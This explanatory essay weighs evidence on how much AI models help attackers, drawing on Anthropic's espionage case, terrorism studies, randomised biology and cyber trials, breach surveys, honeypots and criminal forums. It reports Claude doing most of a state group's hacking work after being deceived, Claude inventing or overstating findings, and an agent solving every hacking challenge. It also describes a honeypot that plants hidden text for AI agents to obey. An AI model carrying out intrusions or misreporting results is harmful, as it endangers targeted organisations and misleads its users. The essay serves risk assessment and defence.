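The best-known AI-assisted cyberattack failed against most of its targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" without giving an exact number. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

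Anthropic doesn't explain why the other attempts failed. Some targets probably had good defences, and the bans that followed over ten days may have interrupted other attempts. Claude's errors were certainly a problem. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, claiming to have passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check everything it told them.

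Uplift can be large even when the success rate is low. Suppose "a handful" means 5, so that the group breached 17% of its targets, and that without Claude it could have attacked only 5 organisations in the same period and breached 2 of them, or 40%. Using Claude would then have cut the group's success rate by more than half but raised the number of victims from 2 to 5.

The 80–90% figure doesn't measure uplift either, though it suggests an upper limit. If human time was the only limit on the group's work, and people would otherwise have had to do everything Claude did, the group could have done five to ten times as much work with the same staff. Time spent on Claude's false findings and any work that human hackers would have skipped as pointless both reduce that multiple.

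Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. That may be true, but this case is poor evidence for it, because the hackers were state-backed professionals. They relied mainly on open-source tools and could presumably have breached a few organisations without AI.

Outside experts were sceptical of the report. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called it a "marketing stunt", and reports Kevin Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic had published no internet addresses or other traces that defenders could check. The complaint is fair, because without them outsiders had to take the account on trust. Anthropic later published such traces for many of its 2026 cases.

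In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubts that attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". But these attackers had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and Anthropic was reporting on a group that succeeded, not on everyone who tried.

According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, independent researchers had also found that AI agents couldn't yet complete multi-step tasks without human input. That objection is now out of date, since agents did nearly all the work in one of the ShinyHunters thefts of 2026. The same article quotes Beaumont saying that the attackers "aren't inventing something new". Anthropic's own description of the attackers' tools supports him, but his point counts only against the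 claim that AI gave them new capabilities, not against the claim that it made them more efficient.

### Grading progress short of success

Since most attempts fail, investigators could learn more by recording how far each one got. Engineers already have a scale for this, NASA's nine-point Technology Readiness Level. Level 1 means someone has observed the basic principles, and level 9 means the complete system has worked in real operations.

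Anthropic used these levels to rate the work of a small Russia-based team building software for a swarm of attack drones. The team had tested its software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Parts that work together in a laboratory are usually at about level 4. The Yemeni group attempted a later-stage test when it launched a rocket, but a project reaches a level only by passing the test.

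Moving from level 2 to level 4 may take a month, while moving from level 6 to level 8 may take years, so analysts shouldn't average the levels as if the steps between them were equal. A level also describes the whole project, including what the team's money, hardware and training contributed.

A comparison group could help isolate the model's contribution. If 40 similar teams worked on a harmless stand-in for a weapon, half of them with a model, and none finished, a count of successes would show no uplift. But if 12 of the 20 teams with the model reached laboratory testing, compared with 4 of the 20 without it, the difference would be 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 28 points.

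Real malicious groups differ in more than whether they use a model. Investigators could still compare how fast a group worked before and after it began using one, as long as they checked whether it also gained money or staff around the same time.

### What terrorism researchers learned from failed plots

Terrorism researchers have studied unsuccessful attacks for much longer and found that results depend heavily on what a dataset includes. In *Countering Terrorism*, Crenshaw and LaFree call the completed attacks that the public hears about the "tip of the iceberg". Dahl's *The Plots that Failed* (2011) reports that the Global Terrorism Database includes failed attacks but leaves out plots that the authorities foiled before anyone attempted them, while a US government database left out both.

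Dahl collected 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans between 1987 and 2010. Police, intelligence agencies or other outsiders stopped 128, the plotters called off 9, and 24 failed for unknown or disputed reasons. Only 15 were attempted and failed. We can learn much less about the plotters' abilities from the other plots, because nobody saw what would have happened if they had gone ahead.

*Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, distinguishes two ways a plot can be unsuccessful. A plot "failed" if the plotters made a mistake or changed their minds, and was "foiled" if someone else intervened. A plot can be both. Of 121 plots since 1993, 82% were at least partly foiled, and only 15 succeeded completely.

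START also recorded the stage each plot reached, from the first stated intention to the attack itself. Of the 42 plots known to have reached the final stage, the authorities had known about 12 since the plotters first discussed them. In most of those 12, undercover officers supplied fake weapons and waited for the plotters to use them, so the government was partly responsible for how far the plots progressed.

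In Foreign Affairs, the political scientist John Mueller describes a man in Rochester, New York, who planned to attack a restaurant with a machete that an FBI operative had bought for him. A record that he had acquired a weapon would be accurate but would overstate what he could do alone. An AI-assisted plot needs the same scrutiny, because a group's progress may come from a foreign government or a hired expert rather than the model.

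#### Would the foiled plots have worked?

*American jihadi terrorism* (Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues, 2016) compared unsuccessful plotters in the United States with people who had killed. Unsuccessful plotters planned to use bombs in 67% of cases, while killers used them in 8% and relied mostly on guns. Killers targeted ordinary citizens 62% of the time, compared with less than 20% for unsuccessful plotters. The figures for killers leave out the Washington sniper murders of 2002, which would have dominated a small sample. Informants took part in over 64% of the unsuccessful plots. Gruenewald and colleagues doubt that the people the authorities stop are "the same breed" as those who succeed.

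The plotters may have been less capable, or they may have chosen a harder method. If the method explains the gap, using AI might lead an amateur to attempt an ambitious bomb plot that kills nobody instead of a shooting that would have killed people.

Mueller and Stewart (2012), in *Terrorism and Counterterrorism Since 9/11*, reviewed 50 Islamist cases and found most of the plotters incompetent. FBI operatives were involved in nearly half the cases. In the ten years after the September 2001 attacks, no terrorist in the United States set off even a primitive bomb. Mueller and Stewart accept that a few plotters, left alone, might have done serious damage.

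The word "foiled" hides this difference. In 2003 President Bush counted six men arrested near Buffalo as one of the al-Qaeda cells that the United States and its allies had broken. The men had attended an al-Qaeda training camp, but Dahl notes that they weren't actively plotting an attack when the FBI arrested them. If the authorities foil 100 plots and only 10 would have worked, they have prevented 10 attacks. AI companies' lists of disrupted operations need the same adjustment, but the companies rarely have the evidence to calculate it.

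Dahl also points out that he lacks data on successful attacks to compare with the failures. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped stop 66 of the 89 domestic plots that outsiders thwarted, but he can't tell whether informants were just as common in successful attacks. Similarly, if 80% of failed AI-assisted attacks contained bad code from a model, that would not show that the code caused the failures. Models might have produced bad code just as often in successful attacks, where a person fixed it.

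### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, wanted to kill on a large scale and had the money to try, but its biological weapons failed. In the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and assets worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars by most estimates. Members sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin around Tokyo, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. In 1993 they released anthrax bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building. Neighbours complained about the smell, but again there were no known cases of disease. Laboratory tests years later matched the bacteria to a strain used in animal vaccines. The sect did far more damage with chemical weapons, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

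Aum had no language model, so its record is evidence of what attackers can do without one. It suggests that money, determination and some scientific training were not enough. A model might have helped a great deal if the main obstacle was a few mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser would have noticed. But if the sect lacked practical laboratory skill, it might have corrected those mistakes and still failed at a later step.

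A modern sect with the same aims could therefore use AI, get much further than Aum did, and still hurt nobody. Its failure would look much like Aum's unless investigators recorded the stage it had reached.

### Does the absence of a catastrophe show that uplift is low?

Nobody has publicly traced an attack that killed thousands of people to help from an AI model. The best argument that this shows low uplift is that if AI had made mass killing easy for amateurs, we would expect at least one of them to have managed it by now. Hundreds of millions of people have used capable models, and some of them surely wish to do great harm. Such an attack would also be hard to miss, whereas a provider can easily overlook a phishing campaign.

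Experts have also overestimated attackers before. Mueller and Stewart cite a 2006 poll in which 79% of experts thought another attack on the scale of September 2001 was certain or likely in the United States by the end of 2011. No such attack happened, and Mueller and Stewart argue that the simplest explanation is that most terrorists weren't very capable.

The best argument on the other side is that catastrophic attacks are so rare that a few years without one are only weak evidence against uplift. Suppose such an attack would happen on average once in 50 years without AI and once in 10 years with it, and that capable models have been available for two years. The chance of seeing no attack in that time is 96% without uplift and 82% with it. Someone who was initially 50% confident in this fivefold uplift should now be 46% confident. After 20 years without an attack, their confidence should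 fall to 17%, if models and safeguards stayed the same throughout.

By the rule of three, two years without an attack make any rate above about 1.5 attacks a year implausible. That is good evidence against extreme claims, such as the claim that today's models have made catastrophe easy. But two years without an attack would be likely whether a very small risk had grown fivefold or not at all.

Safeguards may have prevented some attacks, so the years with few attacks can't show how much the strongest models would help attackers without safeguards. Open-weight models give a partial test because users can remove the safeguards, but these models have usually been less capable than the most capable guarded models.

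Near misses should be more common than catastrophes and therefore more informative, but they are easier to overlook. The Japanese police didn't learn that Aum had released anthrax until nearly two years later, after arresting its members in 1995. When police arrest someone planning a serious attack, the suspect's chat history may show which steps a model helped with and which it got wrong. Collecting these histories systematically could reveal uplift before any attack succeeds.

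## How the records compare with trials and with evidence from victims

A suspect's chat history can show which steps a model helped with, but not how far the suspect would have got without it. Randomised trials can estimate the difference a model makes by having some people attempt the same task without it. But the participants are volunteers working on practice tasks, so researchers also need evidence from the victims of real attacks.

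### Why random assignment supplies the missing comparison

In real life, people choose whether to use AI, and those who choose it may differ from those who don't. Suppose a model doesn't help with a hacking task. Of 200 hackers, 100 are determined and succeed 60% of the time, and 100 are casual and succeed 20% of the time. If 80 of the determined hackers and 20 of the casual ones use the model, users will succeed 52% of the time and non-users 28%, so the model will appear to nearly double the success rate.

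In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the model. Each group then contains about 50 determined and 50 casual hackers, and both groups succeed about 40% of the time. Random assignment also evens out differences that nobody thought to measure. If the group with the model does better by more than chance can explain, the model is the likely cause, and the gap between the groups estimates average uplift. A trial can't measure uplift for an individual, because nobody sees what any one participant would have done in the other group.

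Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the 120 teams using AI agents in the NeuroGrid hacking contest finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. Teams registered for a category instead of being assigned to one at random, so the gap may be partly due to skill, since people who can set up an AI agent for a contest may also be better hackers.

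Randomized trials can also go wrong. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people in the comparison group may use AI secretly, participants may influence one another, and a company may update its model during the trial. It also treats each trial as evidence about one combination of people, task and model, not about AI in general.

### Novices in a laboratory

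*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers were off, so this trial comes closer to measuring what the models can do than a provider's records of conversations with safeguards on.

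The main test was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%).

This is weak evidence that the models added nothing. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

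Partial progress was more informative. At 21 of 22 recorded steps, a larger share of the group with models succeeded. In the task of growing human cells, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% without, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

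Some readers took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on manual skill that a chatbot can't teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and chats. In one task, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a list before joining them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 participants with models as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

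The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 people with models who requested any materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another 4 used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could work, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. If good advice had given all 60 a workable plan and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who got the plan right may also have been more careful at the bench.

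Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The same trial might therefore find more uplift today.

### Novices at a computer

Studies that test only written answers find larger effects. Zhang gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI.

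Only 47 of the 57 participants were assigned at random. The other ten, who had no science background, alternated between working with and without AI. Alternating lets researchers compare each person with themselves, but it controls for differences between tasks less reliably than random assignment.

AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets of questions, where participants scored 0.58 without it and 0.53 with it. Everyone working on that set had received the key scientific paper. Zhang suggests that this removed the need to search for information, so finding the right source may account for much of the uplift elsewhere. The models alone often beat the novices using them, which suggests that uplift could grow as people learn when to trust the models' answers.

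The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar result for a task closer to laboratory work. Non-experts with leading models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. The practical gain depends on the success rate without a model. For example, the same odds ratio could mean a rise from 10% to 34% or from 50% to 82%.

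An Amazon trial with a much larger group found less uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some planned with an unreleased model from the start, some used only the internet, and some planned without the model and revised with it the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

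Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the uplift for radiological plans met this threshold. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and the uplift fell below the threshold in a second test.

The 10% rule can miss a large relative increase in the risk of a rare disaster. Graders gave the biological plans written with the model a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. If the plans written without it had scored 1%, the model would have multiplied the estimated risk by 2.6, but the difference of 1.6 percentage points would be far below the rule's 10-point threshold on that measure. A finding of "no material uplift" in biology therefore doesn't rule out such an increase.

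A very difficult test can also fail to detect uplift. In the trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 17 of the 20 novices scored zero, so the test could hardly have shown a difference between the two models even if one was somewhat more helpful.

### A cyber trial that dated within months

RAND ran its cyber trial from September 2025 to January 2026 for the UK AI Security Institute. The 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks, and half of them could use models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave them the basic skills or the motivation to get started.

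The safeguards were on in this trial. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times. The results therefore apply to chatbots with safeguards in late 2025, not to the full ability of the models.

RAND's researchers soon tried the same challenges with an AI agent. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. They gave it simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, compared with the eight hours the human participants had, and the total cost was less than $20.

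The second test had no human novices, so it doesn't show how many people could install the agent and direct it. The original results for people without AI are still a useful comparison, because they should change much more slowly than the results for people with chatbots, which went out of date when better tools arrived. Novices without AI almost never completed the harder attacks, and an agent that needs little skill to operate now completes all of them. Together, the two studies are strong evidence of access gain on these challenges.

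The challenges are weaker evidence about real networks, where defenders may notice an intruder and respond. Sperisen and colleagues point out that the challenges had no active defenders, and that AI may be helping defenders as well as attackers.

### What volunteers leave out

Real attackers differ from volunteers in ways that could raise or lower uplift. A volunteer loses little by giving up, while an attacker may have a grievance or need money. Attackers also risk arrest, which may discourage some long before they reach the limits of their ability.

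Persistence can change the result of a trial even if the model stays the same. Suppose someone has a 5% chance of success each month without AI and 10% with it:

| Time spent | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| 1 year | 46% | 72% | 26 points |
| 5 years | 95% | 99.8% | about 4 points |

A trial would find little uplift if it were short, or if it were so long that almost everyone eventually succeeded with or without a model. Hong and colleagues' participants had eight weeks and could not study outside their sessions. An extremist with a year to work might gain more from a model than they did.

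Money can also either reduce or increase how much a model helps. A wealthy group can hire an expert, which leaves less for a model to add, or pay for many AI agents at once, which no volunteer in these trials did. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

### What breached companies report

Victims can describe attacks by people whom no AI provider has caught. IBM (2026) reported in July that one in four malicious data breaches was AI-enabled, a share 56% higher than a year earlier, which implies a rise from about 16%. For the report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Most of the AI-enabled attacks involved deepfakes (imitations of a real person's voice or appearance) or malware.

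The figure depends on what the organisations knew or believed about their attackers, and IBM's announcement gives no criteria for calling a breach AI-enabled. A finance worker may learn that the "boss" on a video call was a fake, but a company usually can't tell whether a chatbot improved the email used to steal an employee's password. It will therefore miss many cases, and it may also blame AI for a convincing email that a person wrote.

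Better recognition could therefore explain the increase. Suppose attackers used AI in half of all malicious breaches in both years. If victims recognised it 32% of the time in the first year and 50% in the second, the reported share would still rise from 16% to 25%. AI use probably did grow, given what the providers saw over the same period, but the survey can't show how much of the 56% increase is due to that growth rather than to better recognition by victims.

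According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), AI-driven attacks add an average of $1 million to the cost of a breach. AI-enabled breaches cost about $6 million each, compared with $4.99 million for breaches in general. But these attacks were concentrated in financial services and energy, and the average breach in financial services cost $6.3 million. Attackers who use AI may choose targets where any breach is expensive. A fairer comparison would match breaches with and without AI at companies of similar size in the same industry, though the attackers might still differ in skill.

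Verizon has a much larger collection of cases, separate from the banned accounts that Anthropic shared with it. Almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and companies that investigate break-ins, supplied details of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. The cases run from November 2024 to October 2025. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches and with stolen credentials in 13%.

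In its announcement, Verizon says this is the first time in the report's 19 years that flaws have been the most common way for attackers to get in, and that AI has cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. The breach data alone can't confirm that AI caused the change, because they record how attackers got in but not whether a model helped them.

Slower repairs are another possible cause. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed 26% of the critical flaws on the American government's list of flaws under attack, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43, and the typical organisation had 50% more of them to fix. Even if attackers had worked no faster, they would probably have got in through more of these flaws.

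Verizon's figures on ransomware add some evidence about the results of attacks. Ransomware's share of breaches rose from 44% to 48%, but 69% of victims didn't pay, and the median ransom fell from $150,000 to just under $140,000. If AI was helping ransomware groups in 2025, it wasn't obviously helping them collect more from each victim, though it could still have helped them attack more victims.

### A British warning and a count of exploited flaws

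Verizon's cases end in October 2025, before AI agents carried out several of the thefts that Anthropic and Google later described. CyberScoop's more recent *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that helps organisations resist cyberattacks, described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen.

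This warning covers people whom AI companies can't easily observe. But to turn its "marked rise" into a rate, we would need to know how many attacks the agency examined, how it recognised AI in them, and whether victims had become more likely to report attacks. Government agencies also tend to hear about serious attacks more often than minor ones.

Counts of exploited flaws provide firmer numbers but less information about AI. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

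The number of exploited flaws can rise sharply even if the share exploited stays the same. At 1.4%, an increase from 50,000 flaws to 100,000 would double the number exploited, from 700 to 1,400. But defenders also use AI to find flaws, and attackers learn where to look when a flaw is published. Some of the extra exploitation could come from AI-assisted defence, even if the attackers use no AI. The count also leaves out flaws that attackers are exploiting without anyone having noticed.

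### Decoy servers and criminal forums

Security researchers can also look for AI-driven attackers by setting up a decoy server, or honeypot. It looks like a vulnerable computer but has no legitimate users, so anyone who breaks in is a suspect. *LLM Agent Honeypot*, by Reworr and Volkov of the AI safety group Palisade Research, describes a decoy containing hidden text that a language model might obey but an ordinary attack program would ignore. Reworr and Volkov also timed the replies, since a model usually answers faster than a person.

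Over about three months from late 2024, the decoy recorded roughly 8 million attack attempts and flagged eight possible AI agents. That rate, about one in a million, was clear evidence that agents were then a tiny part of automated attacks on such servers, but we can't infer from it how common they are now.

This method detects only AI that operates the attack itself. If a criminal asks a chatbot to write an attack program and then runs the program, the decoy records only an ordinary program. Skilled attackers may recognise a decoy, and groups that choose valuable targets may never visit it. These errors all make AI use look rarer than it is. But some of the agents a decoy catches may belong to curious researchers rather than criminals.

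Criminal forums show what attackers say to each other. In late 2023, *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, from the security company Sophos, found about 100 posts on AI across two forums, compared with about 1,000 on cryptocurrency over the same period. Many of the criminals were sceptical of the AI tools on offer. These findings date from less than a year after GPT-4 came out, so they describe an early stage of adoption.

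Forum posts are poor evidence of how well a tool works. Sellers exaggerate, and some offer fake products to other criminals. Skilled groups may discuss their methods in private, so beginners are probably over-represented. But many members have posted under the same name for years, and researchers could make more use of their old posts, which may show what they could do before they had AI. Someone who asked for basic programming help in 2021 and sold working malware in 2026 would be a possible case of access gain, if researchers could rule out ordinary learning.

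### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | What it observes | Comparison without AI? | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' records and threat reports | Misuse that a provider detects | No | Either way; striking published cases overstate uplift |
| Randomised trials | Volunteers on set tasks | Yes | Too low for later models; too high if readers treat a written plan as a working attack |
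| Surveys of breached organisations | Victims' beliefs about the attacker | Only breaches by other attackers | Either way; victims miss hidden AI use and may suspect AI wrongly |
| Collections of breach cases | How attackers got in and what they took | Only earlier years | Either way, because defences change too |
| Government warnings | Attacks known to an agency | Only earlier periods | Probably too high, because serious cases stand out |
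| Counts of exploited flaws | Flaws that attackers are known to use | Only earlier years | Too low for attacks; too high if AI gets credit for all growth |
| Decoy servers | Attackers who take the bait | Only other attackers | Too low |
| Criminal forums | What criminals say and sell | Sometimes, in a member's old posts | Either way |

The trials are the only source with a proper comparison group, but they don't cover real attackers, as the other sources do. Agreement between a trial and one of the other sources is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two sources of the same kind.

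The AI companies' reports, Verizon's analysis of banned accounts and the British warning largely agree that AI makes familiar cyberattack methods faster and cheaper. These sources aren't fully independent, since companies and government agencies share information about attackers. But the British warning also covers people who used open models, whom the AI companies would mostly miss.

RAND's trial found no statistically significant gain in speed, which seems to conflict with the recent warnings. Differences in dates and tools explain much of the conflict. RAND tested people chatting with 2025 models, while most of the warnings concern agents that run the commands themselves. When Sperisen and colleagues gave an agent the same challenges, the results were much closer to what investigators were seeing in real attacks.

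These sources don't yet show how large the access gain is in cybercrime. The later test suggests that it could be large, but victims rarely know whether their attacker was an amateur. IBM's survey records whether AI was involved but doesn't cover what the attacker could have done before. Police may be able to find that out after an arrest by checking the suspect's work history and earlier attempts.

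### The gap in biology

Biology has better trials than cybercrime but almost no harmful outcomes to compare them with. No survey counts AI-assisted biological attacks, and no public record contains a series of cases like Verizon's, so researchers can't use real events to check whether a trial is misleading. If a cyber trial found no uplift while attackers were using AI agents to rob companies every week, someone would soon notice the contradiction, but an error in a biology trial could go unnoticed for years.

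The trials' results also differ. Models multiplied the odds of a good answer or procedure by more than four in Zhang's study and the UK AI Security Institute's, while in the laboratory the best estimate was a 1.42-fold increase in success, and the true effect could have been zero. Part of the difference is real, because a correct procedure still has to be carried out. But the notebooks from the laboratory trial show that wrong advice also contributed, so the laboratory results may move closer to the written ones as models improve.

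The providers' records don't fill the gap, because Anthropic's five biological cases involved working scientists, while these trials tested people with little training. A trained virologist can spot a wrong answer and already has a laboratory, so their uplift could be larger or smaller than a novice's. A laboratory trial with experienced biologists, using a safe stand-in for a dangerous virus, would make the two kinds of evidence easier to compare.

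### Combining a trial with an estimate of attempts

A trial estimates how much a model changes the chance of success, but the number of extra successes also depends on how many people try. If N people attempt a task each year, p is their chance of success without models, and R is the ratio of success with models to success without them, then:

extra successes per year = N × p × (R − 1)

The laboratory trial can supply two of these numbers. Five of the 76 people without models completed the core tasks, so p is about 6.6%. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the core tasks gives an R of 1.32. No one knows how many people attempt anything like this, so this estimate assumes N is 100, with a plausible range from 20 to 500. The best guess is then 100 × 0.066 × 0.32, or about 2.1 extra successes a year.

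The last column below shows how that answer changes when one number varies across its range and the other two stay at their best guesses.

| Quantity | Best guess | Range | Extra successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (N) | 100 | 20 to 500 | 0.4 to 11 |
| Chance of success without models (p) | 6.6% | 2.8% to 14.5% | 0.9 to 4.6 |
| Ratio of success with models to without (R) | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | −2.0 to 8.9 |

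If the three errors are independent and follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for quantities that multiply, about 95% of the combined results lie between 3 fewer successes a year and 20 more. Uncertainty about N raises the top of this range the most. Whether successes rise or fall depends on whether R exceeds 1, which Hong and colleagues consider about 78% likely.

These would be successes at the trial's tasks, not attacks, and each would still leave an attacker far from causing mass harm. The participants also had a free, fully equipped laboratory. If only 1 in 100 would-be attackers could get one, and the rest had no chance of succeeding, the best guess would fall from 2.1 successes a year to about one every 50 years.

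A larger trial would narrow the ranges for p and R, but it can't estimate N. N has to come from police and intelligence agencies or from the providers' records, with planted accounts or capture-recapture used to correct for the people those records miss.

The formula also assumes that models don't affect how many people try. If 100 people a year would try without models, but the promise of help raises that to 150, expected successes rise from 6.6 to 13.1. That is 6.5 extra successes instead of 2.1, and about two-thirds of the 6.5 come from people who would not otherwise have tried. A trial can't detect this effect because the researchers decide how many people take part.
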